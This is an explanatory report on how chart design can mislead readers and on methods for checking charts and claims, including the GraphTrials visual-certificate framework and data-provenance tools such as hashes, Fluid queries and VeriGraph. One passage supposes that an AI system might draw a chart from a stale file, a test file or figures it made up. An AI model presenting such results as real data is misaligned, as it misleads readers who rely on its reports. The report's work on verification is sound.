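A chart's design can cause much larger errors than a reader's eyesight. Suppose two bars show the values 50 and 52 on an axis that starts at 48. The bars are 2 and 4 units high, so a difference of 4% looks like one of 100%, which is 25 times too large. When an axis starts at b, the bar for a value v has height v − b, so the chart multiplies any percentage difference from v by v/(v − b), which here is 50/2 = 25. If the axis started at 40, the factor would be 5, and if it started at zero, there would be no exaggeration.

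If asked what percentage the smaller value is of the larger, a reader who compared the two bar heights perfectly would answer 50%, but the correct answer is 96%. That is an error of 46 points, compared with a median error of about 5 in the experiment by Davis and colleagues. The axis labels are still correct, so a reader who checks the top of each bar against the scale will get 50 and 52. Cleveland and McGill conjecture that people read bar charts mainly by position along the scale, but that length and area probably play a part too. Cutting off the axis makes length and area disagree with position.

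ChatGPT cut off axes in some of the charts from the *Vibe Visualizing* study, but this is not always a mistake. If a patient's temperature rises from 37 to 39 degrees, an axis that starts at zero makes the fever hard to see. A line or dots are safer than bars here because they show values by position and have no length to misread.

Gaps between two lines can mislead even when the axis starts at zero. Suppose a chart has one line for film budgets and another for earnings, and earnings are always $50 million higher. The profit is the vertical distance between the lines, but where both lines climb at 60 degrees, the shortest distance between them is only half that. A reader who judges profits by how close the lines look will conclude that they shrank. Cleveland and McGill discuss a similar chart by William Playfair, an early user of statistical graphs, in which the gap between two curves shows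 England's trade balance with the East Indies. Plotting the difference as a third line would let people read it by position.

Marks can also hide each other. If 50 patients aged 60 each waited 20 days, a scatterplot of age against waiting time shows them as one dot. A common remedy is to make the dots partly transparent, so that places with more patients look darker. With dots of 10% opacity, a stack of 10 reaches 65% of full darkness, and a stack of 50 reaches 99.5%. A stack of 500 looks the same as a stack of 50, so the plot can no longer show where most of the patients are. Counting the patients in each small region and colouring the region by its count avoids this problem.

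*Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025) measured a related difficulty, crossing lines, in three-dimensional drawings of networks. Accuracy was around 25% higher when few lines crossed than when many did. It ranged from 82% under the best combination of conditions to 43% under the worst, where people also took longer. Three-dimensional networks are harder to read than most charts, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary line chart with a few crossings.

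Correlation, the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together, is hard to judge by eye because even a moderate correlation narrows the cloud of points only slightly. The usual measure of correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The typical vertical distance of the points from the best-fitting line is √(1 − r²) times their overall vertical spread. This is 87% of the spread at r = 0.5 and 44% at r = 0.9. Readers will therefore find it hard to check a report's claim that a correlation of 0.5 is "clear from the chart".

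Experiments on correlation usually show people two plots and ask which has the stronger correlation. The researchers adjust the difference based on the answers until people can only just detect it. Harrison and colleagues ranked chart types by how small a difference in correlation people could detect. *ReVISit 2* (2025), which presents software for running such studies online, repeated their experiment and confirmed its findings for scatterplots and for parallel coordinates, a design that draws each record as a line across several vertical axes. People who can tell which of two plots has the stronger correlation may still be unable to estimate either correlation.

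### Patterns in uncertain data

Many charts show estimates rather than known values, such as average waiting times in districts where only a few patients replied to a survey. A map that fills each district with one colour makes an unreliable estimate look the same as a reliable one. Readers may see a cluster of long waits that the data do not support, even if every colour is correct.

In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested whether other designs would hide such patterns. They adapted the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which people look for a digit made of coloured dots among dots of another colour. Each dot stood for an uncertain estimate, like a district on a map. The researchers varied both the average difference between digit and background and the uncertainty of each estimate. Each of 137 people viewed 125 images and either picked a digit or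 reported seeing none.

When each dot had one colour, as on a standard map, people read the digit about equally well however uncertain the estimates were. Adding a second colour scale that made less certain dots look more faded hardly changed this, even though the map now showed the uncertainty.

Two other designs did make the digit harder to read as uncertainty rose. Both draw random values from the range that each estimate allows. One splits the dot into small cells and colours each cell according to one of these values, so the cells look alike when the estimate is firm and become a jumble of colours when it is uncertain. The other layers transparent colours, so the dot is a single blend. None of the designs matched conventional statistical tests exactly, so seeing a digit doesn't mean that a test would detect it. The lineup, in which viewers try to pick out the real chart from a set of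 random ones, is a closer visual equivalent of such a test.

The result also matters for honest labelling. An AI-generated map can disclose uncertainty with faded colours and a legend that explains them, but to use that information, readers have to look up each district and discount the pattern they have already seen.

### What the caption tells people to look for

The producer usually writes the title as well as drawing the chart. The same chart of the clinics could have the title "Waits fell at seven of eight clinics" or "Wait more than quadruples at clinic H". Both are true, but someone checking the first will count the shorter bars, get to seven and be satisfied. Nothing in that task would lead them to notice that the mean wait rose.

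People often miss something in plain view while they concentrate on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Mason and colleagues point out that this happens with charts too, and warn that asking viewers for one specific statistic can disconnect them from exploring the data. Their experiment did not test this. The pop-out experiment did not test it either, because Lee, Park and colleagues told participants which feature to watch. Their 91.7% figure is for people already looking for a difference in size. Someone looking for an odd colour might miss an odd size far more often.

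Expectations can also make people report patterns that are not there. When Mason and colleagues showed images with no digit, participants reported one about 3% of the time, even though the instructions were neutral and they could choose "no number". One reason may be that some participants, according to their comments, believed there was always a digit and guessed at the slightest hint. Others answered only if they could make out the whole shape. A title that announces a trend gives readers more reason to expect one, so it may well produce more false sightings. However, neither experiment varied the caption, so neither measured how strongly a stated conclusion sways people.

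A caption can agree with its chart and still be wrong, since both may rest on the same wrong calculation. A careful reader can look at the chart first, write down what it seems to show, and then read the caption. The chart's producer can help by stating any exception in the title, for example "Waits fell at seven clinics and rose by 40 days at the eighth".

### Measuring how complicated a chart looks

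If software could measure how hard a chart is to read, an AI system could simplify its charts before anyone had to check them. Two studies from 2025 compared measurements of chart images with people's impressions of the charts. Both used realistic charts instead of isolated shapes.

In *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (Chu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), 349 people chose which of two images had more "detail or intricacy", over many pairs. The researchers used 27,571 of these choices to score 1,800 images for complexity. Twelve measurements of the images together explained 41% of the variation in scores. The strongest predictors were the density of edges, the number of distinct colours and the number of corners. Images seemed simpler when text took up a moderate share of the space, but more complex when it took up a large share.

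Ellemose and Elmqvist asked 318 people to rate the complexity of 640 charts from the internet on a scale from 1 to 10. None of the four image measurements they tried had a correlation with the ratings above about 0.21, and they concluded that such measurements cannot predict how complex a chart seems. This result doesn't clearly contradict Chu and colleagues, because the two studies mostly tested different things. The three measurements that appear in both also contributed little to the scores in the larger study, and Ellemose and Elmqvist did not measure edges or corners. Features that they coded by hand, such as the type of chart and whether it had an adequate legend, were better predictors and together explained 49% of the variation. Charts with good legends seemed simpler, while those with annotations seemed more complex, perhaps because many of the notes used unexplained specialist terms.

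Both studies measured impressions, and people don't necessarily read a simple-looking chart accurately. Pie charts were rated among the simplest, averaging 2.2, while bar charts averaged 3.4, yet Davis and colleagues found that people read bars more accurately than pies. Scatterplots, which show values by position, averaged 6.4. Familiarity probably explains much of this, since most raters saw charts only a few times a month or less.

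An image score also does not depend on which claim the reader wants to check. The clinic chart would get the same score whether the claim takes one comparison to check or five, so a measure of the work involved has to count the observations each claim requires.

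## How can a chart serve as a proof?

A chart that serves as a proof has to make one fact certain, and it can leave everything else hard to read. A chart that helps people explore a dataset can therefore be a poor proof. GraphTrials, a framework that Förster and colleagues presented in 2024, sets out what a drawing needs to serve as a proof. The journal version, *GRAPHTRIALS* (Förster, Klesen and colleagues, 2025), adds more examples and a longer account of the framework's limits.

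The framework covers graphs in the mathematical sense, which are networks rather than charts. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. For example, the vertices might be bank accounts and the edges transfers between them. Only the connections matter, so a producer can place the vertices anywhere on the page, and two drawings of the same graph can look very different.

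Förster and colleagues want graph drawings that settle a single question for a sceptical audience, whereas most layout software tries to make many properties of a graph fairly readable at once. They mention investigators at the Italian Revenue Agency, who study networks of people and companies when they suspect tax evasion and then must show the financial police their findings. They also have AI systems in mind, because a chatbot can make a plausible statement about a network that its user can't easily verify.

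### Prosecutor, defender and judge

GraphTrials borrows its roles from a criminal trial. The prosecutor, who corresponds to the producer, finds the evidence and draws it. The defender looks for grounds to doubt the drawing. The judge decides from the drawing whether the claim is true. People or programs can act as prosecutor and defender, but the judge is always a human checker. One sceptical person can be both judge and defender.

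A drawing can prove claims that are extremely hard to establish in the first place because, as with other certificates, it doesn't matter how the prosecutor found the evidence.

The defender has to check whether the drawing shows the actual graph and whether a viewer could confuse the drawing with one of a slightly different graph for which the claim is false.

Förster and colleagues use the term "mental model" for what the judge takes away from the drawing, for example "two clumps that touch at one point". The prosecutor can't see the judge's mental model and has to predict it from what psychologists know about pop-out and grouping.

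### Three conditions for a visual certificate

A drawing counts as a visual certificate for a claim if it meets three conditions, two of which come from certifying algorithms.

Förster and colleagues added a condition called unimpeachability. The drawing must be faithful to the graph, and the judge must be able to make out everything the check requires, even if the rest of the drawing is tangled.

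Checkability means that the judge can easily tell from the drawing that the claim is true. Förster and colleagues measure the effort of checking by perceptual complexity, the number of separate observations the judge has to make.

Simplicity means that the claim has a short formal proof using only what the judge can conclude from the mental model. They say it follows that the judge must be able to tell the drawing apart from every false certificate, meaning a drawing that seems to prove the claim for a graph where it is false.

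Even an accurate drawing proves nothing if an inaccurate claim could have produced the same picture. The judge can only go by what they see, so if a true certificate and a false one look the same, the judge has to give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

Förster and colleagues call a property visually provable if every graph with the property has a visual certificate for it, so good drawings of a few convenient examples are not enough.

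### A switch that could split a network

In the first example, a network administrator discovers that two parts of a company's network would lose contact if one switch failed. Mathematicians call a point like this switch a cut-vertex, because removing it separates the graph into pieces. The administrator is the prosecutor and must convince a manager, the judge, to pay for new hardware.

The first drawing places all the devices on a circle and colours the switch red so that the manager can find it. The manager can also see an upper and a lower part with several cables between them, but can't tell whether all of those cables go through the switch. To find out, the manager would have to go round the circle device by device, remembering which part each one belongs to.

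For the second drawing, the administrator uses software that pulls connected devices together and pushes the others apart. The two parts now appear as two clumps that touch at the switch, and the claim looks obvious. But the engineer who designed the network, acting as the defender, objects that another cable could be hidden behind the switch.

An example with invented coordinates makes the objection precise. Suppose the switch is drawn at (0, 0), with one computer at (−2, 1) and another at (2, −1). A straight cable between the computers would pass exactly behind the switch, so on the page it would look the same as two shorter cables that both end there. But if the switch fails, the computers stay connected only if they have the direct cable.

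The second drawing therefore fails the simplicity condition, even if no hidden cable exists. Förster and colleagues add that it arguably fails unimpeachability too, because the judge can't see something the check depends on.

In the third drawing, the administrator moves the switch below everything else, for example to (0, −3). A direct cable between the two computers would still pass through (0, 0), but that spot is now an empty gap, so the cable would be visible. The switch cannot hide a cable between any two other devices, because a straight line between two points never dips below the lower one. The judge sees one group on the left, another on the right, nothing between them, and a single switch connected to both.

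This drawing is worse than the second by the usual standards. It has 26 crossings instead of 19, and the smallest angle between crossing cables drops from about 27 degrees to 7. That makes individual cables harder to follow, but the judge doesn't need to follow them.

### Making the evidence stand out

The second example is set in an actual court, where a prosecutor wants to show that a chain of money transfers links any two suspects. A graph with this property is called connected.

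A standard drawing shows a dense web of transfers, but the defence lawyer points out that it could be two separate networks drawn on top of each other. Lines that cross don't necessarily connect, so a client with no link to the criminals could still appear in the middle of the web.

The prosecutor then highlights a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. For 20 suspects, the tree contains 19 transfers, regardless of how many other transfers there are. In the standard layout, though, the highlighted edges still cross each other in eight places, so the lawyer can raise the same objection about them.

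The final version puts one suspect in the centre and the others on rings around it, by their number of transfers from the centre. Each suspect outside the centre has a highlighted link to someone one ring further in. The proof is that anyone can follow these links inwards from any suspect and arrive at the same person. Crossings in the whole drawing rise from 28 to 63, but crossings between highlighted links fall from eight to none.

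The drawing in the story proves only that transfers connect the suspects, but the judge concludes that they are all affiliated. A company that sells detergent to a money-laundering laundromat would also be in the tree, and the court would need other evidence to tell accomplices from customers and suppliers.

In the third example, an AI system reports whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its starting point. Some of the system's positive answers are wrong, so a person has to filter them. Finding such a route is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, but checking a proposed route is easy.

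The system could place the vertices on a circle in route order, so that the route forms the outer ring. The checker then has to confirm that every link in the ring is there, which becomes slow and error-prone when there are hundreds of links.

Förster and colleagues prefer an adjacency matrix for large graphs. The matrix is a grid with one row and one column for each vertex, and a filled cell means that an edge joins the two. They sort the rows and columns in the order of the route. Here is an invented graph with the route A–B–C–D–E–A and one other edge, between A and C. Filled circles mark the edges on the route, and open circles mark the other edge.

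| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | ● | ○ | | ● |
| B | ● | | ● | | |
| C | ○ | ● | | ● | |
| D | | | ● | | ● |
| E | ● | | | ● | |

Each vertex is next to its successor in the sorted order, so the route forms a diagonal stripe. The step from E back to A fills the two corner cells. If the edge between C and D did not exist, the stripe would have a gap. If the rows were in random order, the same cells would be scattered over the grid and the checker would learn nothing from them.

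According to Förster and colleagues, the checker needs to see three things, the stripe and the two corners, whether the graph has five vertices or five thousand. They acknowledge that screen resolution sets a limit. On a screen 1,000 pixels high, a missing edge in a graph with 1,000 vertices leaves a gap one pixel tall. Seeing a line is easier than seeing that it has no gaps, but their count of three does not distinguish between the two.

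### Counting what the judge has to see

Perceptual complexity describes how the number of observations grows with the size of the graph. Förster and colleagues express it in the notation computer scientists use for the running time of programs. O(1) means the number stays below a fixed limit however large the graph is, and O(n) means it grows at most in proportion to n, the number of vertices. The selection below compares the judge's work with the work of finding the answer by computer, where m is the number of edges.

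| Claim about the graph | Finding the answer by computer | Observations by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| It has a cut-vertex | O(n + m) | O(1) |
| It is connected | O(n + m) | O(n) |
| At least one pair of vertices has no edge | O(n²) | O(1) |
| It has a Hamiltonian cycle | NP-complete | O(1) |
| It has a loop of exactly k vertices | NP-complete | O(k) |
| It can be drawn without crossings | O(n) | O(n) |
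| Any coNP-complete claim | coNP-complete | No visual proof (conjecture) |

A claim that is hard for a computer to establish can be easy for the judge to check. A computer may take far longer to find a Hamiltonian cycle than to find out whether 200 suspects are connected. But the judge can check the cycle with only three observations, because the prosecutor has already found it and arranged the rows in its order. To confirm that the suspects are connected, the judge has to look at 200 points to see that the tree reaches them all.

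To confirm that a loop has exactly k vertices, the judge has to count them. Förster and colleagues suspect that even a number of observations proportional to the graph's size may be too many for people.

Förster and colleagues also define perceptual complexity in two ways, as the number of observations and as the time the judge needs. These definitions agree only if all observations take about the same time. Checking a stripe of 1,000 cells for gaps probably takes longer than noticing a red corner. They leave open whether response times depend on perceptual complexity, so the right-hand column of the table contains predictions, not measurements.

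### Can a drawing prove that something is absent?

The last row of the table covers claims such as "this graph has no Hamiltonian cycle". Deciding whether such a claim is true is a coNP-complete problem, one of the hardest in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

Some graphs without a Hamiltonian cycle probably have no drawing that makes the absence easy to check. Suppose every such graph had one. A judge checks a drawing in steps, such as finding the clumps and looking for a gap between them, and a program with computer vision could repeat those steps. The drawing would then be a short certificate that the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, and a program could check it quickly. That would make NP and coNP the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

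In this argument, Förster and colleagues assume that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has proved, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure that a program could imitate. They therefore present the result as a conjecture. In 2024 they wrote that coNP-complete problems have no visual proofs, but in the journal version they wrote that such problems have none "in general". The change matters because many individual graphs do have a visual proof.

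For example, a graph with a cut-vertex can't have a Hamiltonian cycle, because the route would have to pass through that vertex twice to visit both sides and return. So the administrator's third drawing is also a visual proof that the company's network has no such route. Förster and colleagues give an example about colouring. If four vertices are all joined to each other, three colours aren't enough to give all neighbours different colours, and a drawing can show this by highlighting the four. But some graphs need a fourth colour without containing four such vertices, and the producer then has to find another argument.

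Some claims of absence can be proved visually for every graph in which they are true. One example is the claim that there is no way to divide the vertices into two teams so that every edge joins members of opposite teams. A loop with an odd number of vertices makes this division impossible, because the teams have to alternate around the loop and the last vertex would be on the same team as the first. Every graph that can't be divided this way contains an odd loop, so highlighting one is enough to prove the claim. Förster and colleagues suggest a way to check that the loop is odd without counting its vertices. They sort a matrix in the order of the loop and make the even-numbered rows and columns thicker than the odd-numbered ones. The cell that closes the loop lies where the first row meets the last column. This cell is square if the loop is odd, because both are thin, and rectangular if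 the loop is even.

### A line chart of the clinics

Förster and colleagues don't apply their conditions to ordinary charts of data, but the conditions don't depend on networks. The application to the eight clinics below is this report's own.

Suppose a producer wants to prove that most waits fell. It draws two vertical scales from 0 to 60 days, the left for waits before the new booking system and the right for waits after it. A straight line connects each clinic's two values, so a falling line means a shorter wait. The chart gives the short proof that simplicity requires, because the claim is true if there are eight lines and at least five of them fall.

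The chart is faithful if each clinic in the table has one line with the correct ends. Its shape determines whether the judge can read it. Förster and colleagues cite about 2 degrees as the smallest difference in slope that people can perceive. If the scales are 300 pixels high and 300 pixels apart, a fall of one day slopes by just under 1 degree. The lines for clinics E, F and G would look level, and C's fall of two days would be slightly below the limit. Only A, B and D would clearly fall, and three of eight is not a majority. With the scales 60 pixels apart, a one-day fall slopes by almost 5 degrees. The limit is only a rough guide for charts, since readers can also compare the ends of a line with the scale. Still, the same data can evidently pass or fail the test depending on the width of the chart.

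Overlapping lines would be a worse problem. In a different table of nine clinics, suppose four waits fell, each along its own line, and the other five all rose from 20 days to 22. The five rising lines would lie exactly on top of each other and look like one. A reader would count four falling lines and one rising line and wrongly conclude that most waits fell. A chart of only five clinics, four with falls and one with a rise, would look identical, and there the claim would be true. A program that compared every line with the table would find no mistake, because all nine lines would be present and correct.

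Printing each clinic's name at the end of its line would expose the overlap. It would be better to prevent the overlap by giving each clinic its own row, with a dot to the left or right of zero showing the change in its wait. If the producer also sorts the rows from the largest fall to the largest rise, the judge can decide the claim from the fifth of the eight rows, because if that dot is to the left of zero, the four above it must be too. In the original table, the fifth row shows a fall of only one day, so the producer should print the number beside the dot.

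The judge still has to confirm that every row is there and in order, as with any sorted list. This is easy with eight clinics. With 800, the judge could see most errors in the order but would need help counting the rows.

### What tests with people have found

Neither version of GraphTrials reports an experiment with human judges. Förster and colleagues call user studies the most important open problem. The journal version describes a small trial from May 2025 with ChatGPT as the judge. Good certificates helped it reach the right answer, but for the spanning tree and the Hamiltonian cycle it relied on indirect signs instead of checking the claim. It also did not always object to potentially misleading drawings, such as the one where a cable could hide behind the switch. Much stronger models have come out since. The trial is also weak evidence about people, who may make different errors.

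*Visualizing Treewidth* (Chiu, Depian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a human test. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To prove that it is small, a producer sorts the vertices into small overlapping groups and arranges the groups as a tree. The checker must confirm that every vertex and every edge appears in some group, and that the groups containing each vertex are connected within the tree. The researchers draw each group as a disc and use coloured lines to join copies of the same vertex in different discs. They argue that these drawings meet the three conditions of GraphTrials, but admit that the check is not instantaneous.

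Twelve people, ten of them PhD students, looked at one small graph drawn in five styles and rated how easy each style would make five tasks, such as confirming that every edge appears in a group. The style with a matrix in each disc got the worst ratings on nearly every task. Chiu and colleagues suggest that people are less familiar with matrices. These matrices also served a different purpose from the sorted one for Hamiltonian cycles. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a drawing that needs few observations in theory will be easy for people.

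The drawings that participants found best-looking were not the ones they found easiest to check. The matrix style came second for visual quality, with an average of 3.5 out of 5. The style that kept each vertex in the same relative position as in a drawing of the whole graph came last, with 2.33, but participants did well on the checking tasks when using it. On average, they rated the importance of being able to verify the defining properties at 4.17 and the importance of having few crossings at 3.08.

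One participant noticed that a track was missing from a preliminary version of one drawing, so a checker did catch a producer's mistake by looking at the drawing. But this is only one case, and Chiu and colleagues did not plant errors to see how many people would find them. The ratings measure only how easy the tasks seemed, and Chiu and colleagues call for a larger study of actual performance.

*ENDER* (Harriman, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately students answered questions about school geometry proofs, rather than charts. Its software displays a written proof beside its diagram and marks on the diagram what the proof has established at each step. Twelve secondary school students answered questions about eight proofs, five of which contained errors. The six who used the software scored 80% on average, compared with 58% for the six who saw an ordinary written proof with a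 fixed diagram. The gap was largest for finding and correcting mistakes.

Students without the software made 42 errors because they misremembered what the proof had already shown, while students with it made 13. That fits the idea in GraphTrials that a good drawing reduces how much the judge has to remember. But the software also turned parts of the diagram red where a step lacked something it needed, so it did part of the defender's job. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the argument on the diagram from the effect of having its weak points marked, and with only six students in each group, the size of the gain is uncertain.

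### Why not just run a program?

A short program could check a cut-vertex or a Hamiltonian cycle without any drawing, and Förster and colleagues concede that this could be much faster and need less software. They give two reasons for using a drawing anyway. First, the best form of evidence depends on the audience. A specialist who understands the property and trusts the code may be satisfied with a program's "yes", but in court it may be better to show people the evidence with a short explanation than to tell them that software analysed the network and found it. Second, a drawing can expose faults in the software that produced it. The judge may notice that the picture shows the wrong network or that the supposed route has a gap.

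The first reply depends on an audience that can follow the explanation. The administrator's manager has to understand why a single connecting switch is a risk, and someone who has never seen an adjacency matrix must learn to read one. GraphTrials also assumes an objective judge, who has no prior opinion about the data and accepts a claim only when it is beyond doubt. Real managers and judges have expectations, and some will distrust a drawing just because it looks different from the one they know.

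Large graphs weaken both replies because a visual certificate has to include the whole graph as well as the evidence, and a screen may not have enough pixels for that. Letting the judge zoom in would help, but Förster and colleagues worry that a judge who chooses where to look will be guided more by expectations and less by the drawing. In other cases, interaction could strengthen the proof. For example, if the manager could drag the switch aside in the second drawing, any cable behind it would become visible.

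The harder problem is that GraphTrials needs a program anyway. No judge can compare a drawing of 5,000 transfers with the bank's records, so the defender has to do it, and at that size the defender will be software. A sceptic might ask why a judge who trusts this program shouldn't also trust one to check the claim. One answer is that the comparison is the same for every claim. Förster and colleagues point out that a defender written for a particular style of drawing could be reused for all later proofs in that style, so people would have only one program to examine thoroughly.

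They list such a defender among the tools still to be built. For the clinic chart, it would be a short program that confirms every row of the table has one line, both ends of each line are in the right place, and no two lines coincide. Like any checking program, it would have to come from someone other than the producer and work from the original table.

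## How can a reader know that a chart or number comes from the real data?

A chart can match its table even though the table is out of date. Suppose the health authority corrects the typing error at clinic H and publishes a new file, in which the wait is 12 days instead of 52. An AI system that still has the old file will draw one very tall bar for H. The bar's height agrees with the old table, so a defender program that compares the two finds nothing wrong. The chart would look just as convincing if the system had used a test file, a filtered copy or figures it had made up.

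### Five ways to show where a result came from

To catch this, a reader needs to know where the chart came from. The table lists remedies roughly from weakest to strongest, and a producer can combine them.

| Remedy | What it establishes | What the reader still has to trust | What a non-programmer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named source | Which data the producer claims to have used | That the producer used them, and used them correctly | Find the source and look up a few figures |
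| Released code | Which steps the producer claims to have taken | That this code gave the result, and that the steps are right | Ask someone who programs to read it |
| Re-execution | That the code gives the reported result from a particular file | The file, the method and whoever reran the code | Read an independent report of the rerun |
| Published hash | That a file is identical to the published one | Whoever published the hash, and the contents of the file | Compare two short codes |
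| Provenance tracked by the runtime | Which data went into each number | The tracking software, the file and the choice of calculation | Point at a number and see the cells behind it |

Naming a source takes the producer little effort and can be useful to the reader. A reader who looks up clinic H in the authority's current file will find the 12 days within a minute. Many documents don't even name a source. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientific papers typically don't link their empirical claims to data, which makes the claims hard for reviewers to check.

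Released code would show a programmer whether an AI system averaged the film budgets or added them up, but it may not be the code that produced the result. Much data analysis happens in computational notebooks, which mix code, text and results on one page. Users can run the pieces of code in any order, and Bond, Pake and colleagues (2026) list accidental out-of-order runs among the known weaknesses of notebooks. After such a run, the number on the page may differ from what the code gives when run from top to bottom.

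Rerunning the code catches this, as well as numbers that no code produced. It does not catch a wrong method, because code that adds up budgets instead of averaging them will give the same total every time. Writing a second program from a description of the task is a better test of the method, since both programs would have to contain the same mistake for it to go unnoticed. If the data are confidential, an auditor with access can rerun the code for the reader, who then has to trust the auditor.

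The fingerprint in a tool receipt is a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the health authority publishes the hash of its corrected file, anyone who has the AI system's file can compute that file's hash with a free tool and see that the two differ. However, saving a spreadsheet again can change its hash even when every figure stays the same, so a mismatch is a reason to check the data but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

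It matters who publishes the hash, because a producer that analysed the wrong file can publish a valid hash of that file. The hash also doesn't show that the analysis used the file. Showing that requires a rerun or a receipt from separate software that ran the program. Like a signature, a hash doesn't show whether the analysis was right.

The last remedy relies on the runtime, the software that executes a program. Some runtimes can record which earlier values went into each value they compute. If a reader points at the mean new wait of 27.75 days, the page can then highlight the eight cells used to compute it. If the system had silently left out clinic H, the mean would be 24.3 days and only seven cells would be highlighted, which a reader could notice without reading any code.

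### Turning a phrase into a query

Most claims in a report are sentences, and a runtime can't trace words that somebody typed. Piscitelli and colleagues have a program compute the words instead. Their transparent documents are web pages in which small queries over a table produce phrases such as "better than". The queries are written in Fluid, an open-source programming language whose runtime tracks provenance. When a reader hovers over a phrase, the page highlights the cells that the query used and marks other phrases that depend on the same cells.

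Few authors would write such queries by hand, so a language model writes them. One AI agent searches the text for phrases that a program could compute from the data, including numbers, comparisons and superlatives. The author picks one. A second agent receives the table, some ready-made functions and the paragraph with the phrase marked, and writes a Fluid query to replace the phrase. The system runs the query and compares the result with the original words. If the query fails or produces different words, the agent receives an error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

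One of the paper's examples is "training time growing from 67 to 106 seconds". The query for "growing" looks up the two times, compares them and passes the result to a function that returns "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging", so the wording depends on the data. In another example, the phrase "does not further improve" changes to "further improves" when the researchers change the results in the table.

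Sometimes the agent writes a query that runs but produces different wording from the author's. The author can then change the text to match the query's result, since the original claim may have been wrong. Otherwise, the author hovers over the new phrase, looks at the highlighted cells, and accepts or rejects the query.

The links cover only the words a query produces. One sentence in the paper's main example reports "significantly better" accuracies. In the Fluid version, a query produces "better", but "significantly" is ordinary typed text. The query only tests which accuracy is higher, so a lead of a hundredth of a point would also produce "better". Piscitelli and colleagues expect words like "significantly" and "sharply" to be difficult, because their meaning depends on the context and partly on the reader. A reader who sees the highlighted cells could easily assume they support the whole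 phrase.

### When the right words come from the wrong cells

A wrong query can return the right phrase by chance. For example, the sentence "Clinic C now has a longer wait than clinic D" is true because the new waits are 28 and 25 days, and a correct query compares those two cells. But a query that compares the waits from before the booking system, 30 and 28 days, also returns "longer", and the system would accept it. Wrong queries will often match comparisons because comparisons have so few possible results. They are less likely to match numbers, but they still can. In the clinic table, 28 is both C's new wait and D's old one.

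Changing the data exposes the mistake. If someone sets C's new wait to 20 days and reruns both queries, the correct query returns "shorter" and the wrong one still returns "longer". Piscitelli and colleagues call this counterfactual testing. In one of their examples, the agent was supposed to look up the running time of a model called LSTM, but its query looked up LSTM2 instead. They found the mistake only when they changed the table. Hovering can also reveal such errors if the reader notices that the highlighted cells are in the wrong row or column.

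Piscitelli and colleagues evaluated the query-writing agent on a sample from SciGen, a collection of tables from scientific papers and the text describing them. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, and ran it five times. It wrote correct queries in 74.9% of cases when it was told the phrase to reproduce, but in only 57.1% when it had to work out the missing words itself.

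The agent's success rate varied widely with the type of phrase. It was 97% for minimums and maximums, 77.3% for simple look-ups, just over 68% for comparisons, 20% for differences between values and 0% for rankings. The agent succeeded more often with phrases that combined two of these types (91%) than with phrases of only one type (62%), perhaps because the combined phrases gave the model clearer clues. It always failed with phrases that combined three.

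In the counterfactual tests, 121 of 300 runs contained at least one error, although 42 of these eventually succeeded. Piscitelli and colleagues also describe three problems that can come from the text or the table rather than the agent: a false comparison, a wrong number, or a phrase that fits more than one column. For example, if a model's training time and execution time are both 90 seconds, "90 seconds" could refer to either.

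A better model would probably write better queries, but accidental matches will remain possible as long as matching the phrase is the only automatic test. So far, people write the counterfactual tests by hand, and only for the evaluation, but Piscitelli and colleagues plan to generate them automatically and add them to the authoring tool. They have not measured how often readers notice that the wrong cells are highlighted. In their SciGen examples, the links go back only to the tables printed in the papers, so a reader would need other evidence that those tables match the original experiments.

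### Explaining the steps in between

Highlighted cells show where a calculation started, but not the intermediate steps. Bond and colleagues address this with what they call literate execution, which also uses Fluid. A programmer attaches a note to an intermediate value in a calculation. The program generates the note's text when it runs, so the note can contain figures from the data. When a reader clicks on part of a chart, Fluid traces the calculation backwards and displays any values with notes that it finds.

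Their main example uses a report by the UK's Climate Change Committee assessing the government's plans for adapting to climate change. A bar chart shows how well the actions assigned to the environment department, Defra, address the risks. Hovering over a segment highlights the matching rows in a table of 251 actions and shows a note about the risks involved.

The chart's title refers to actions assigned to Defra, but a reader who looks at the rows can see that many of them name other bodies too, because the program includes every action whose list of owners mentions Defra. Someone who wants to hold the department responsible would need to know that.

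The note in this example is also a little misleading. It begins "4 risk descriptors contribute to this segment" but names only two, flooding and sea level rise. The program counts one risk for each action but removes duplicates before listing them, so 4 is the number of actions. Fluid traced every value correctly, and a reader can spot the mismatch by counting the listed risks.

Bond and colleagues have not yet tested literate execution with users. They also describe two technical limits. A note can't refer to the value it is attached to, so it can't, for example, draw a histogram of its own table. Fluid also doesn't record a dependency when a program only looks up a value, so the highlighting can omit cells that a reader would expect to see, which is a more serious problem for someone checking a result. Readers can see which data contributed to a result but not yet which operations the program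 applied to them. Someone also has to write the whole analysis in Fluid, which few analysts know.

### An AI agent that records its own evidence

Most AI agents analyse data in Python. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to record its evidence while it works in Python. The record is a network that leads from the data files through the calculations to the final claims.

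The model builds this network with three kinds of step. When it runs code, the system keeps the code so that others can rerun it and recompute any value. To state a fact, the model writes a sentence with gaps, which the system fills with computed values. The system rejects sentences without gaps. To draw a conclusion, the model has to list the earlier claims that support it and give a reason. At the end, the model marks its final claims, and the system keeps only those claims and what leads to them.

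Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a small, apparently invented table of three warehouses. Warehouse A has 120 items in stock and sells 30 a day, so it will run out in 4 days, but a delivery takes 6. The other two warehouses will get their deliveries in time. The model outputs A's 4 days of stock, its 2-day shortfall and its risk score as three separate facts, along with the conclusion that A should be restocked first. A manager can check each fact with a calculator.

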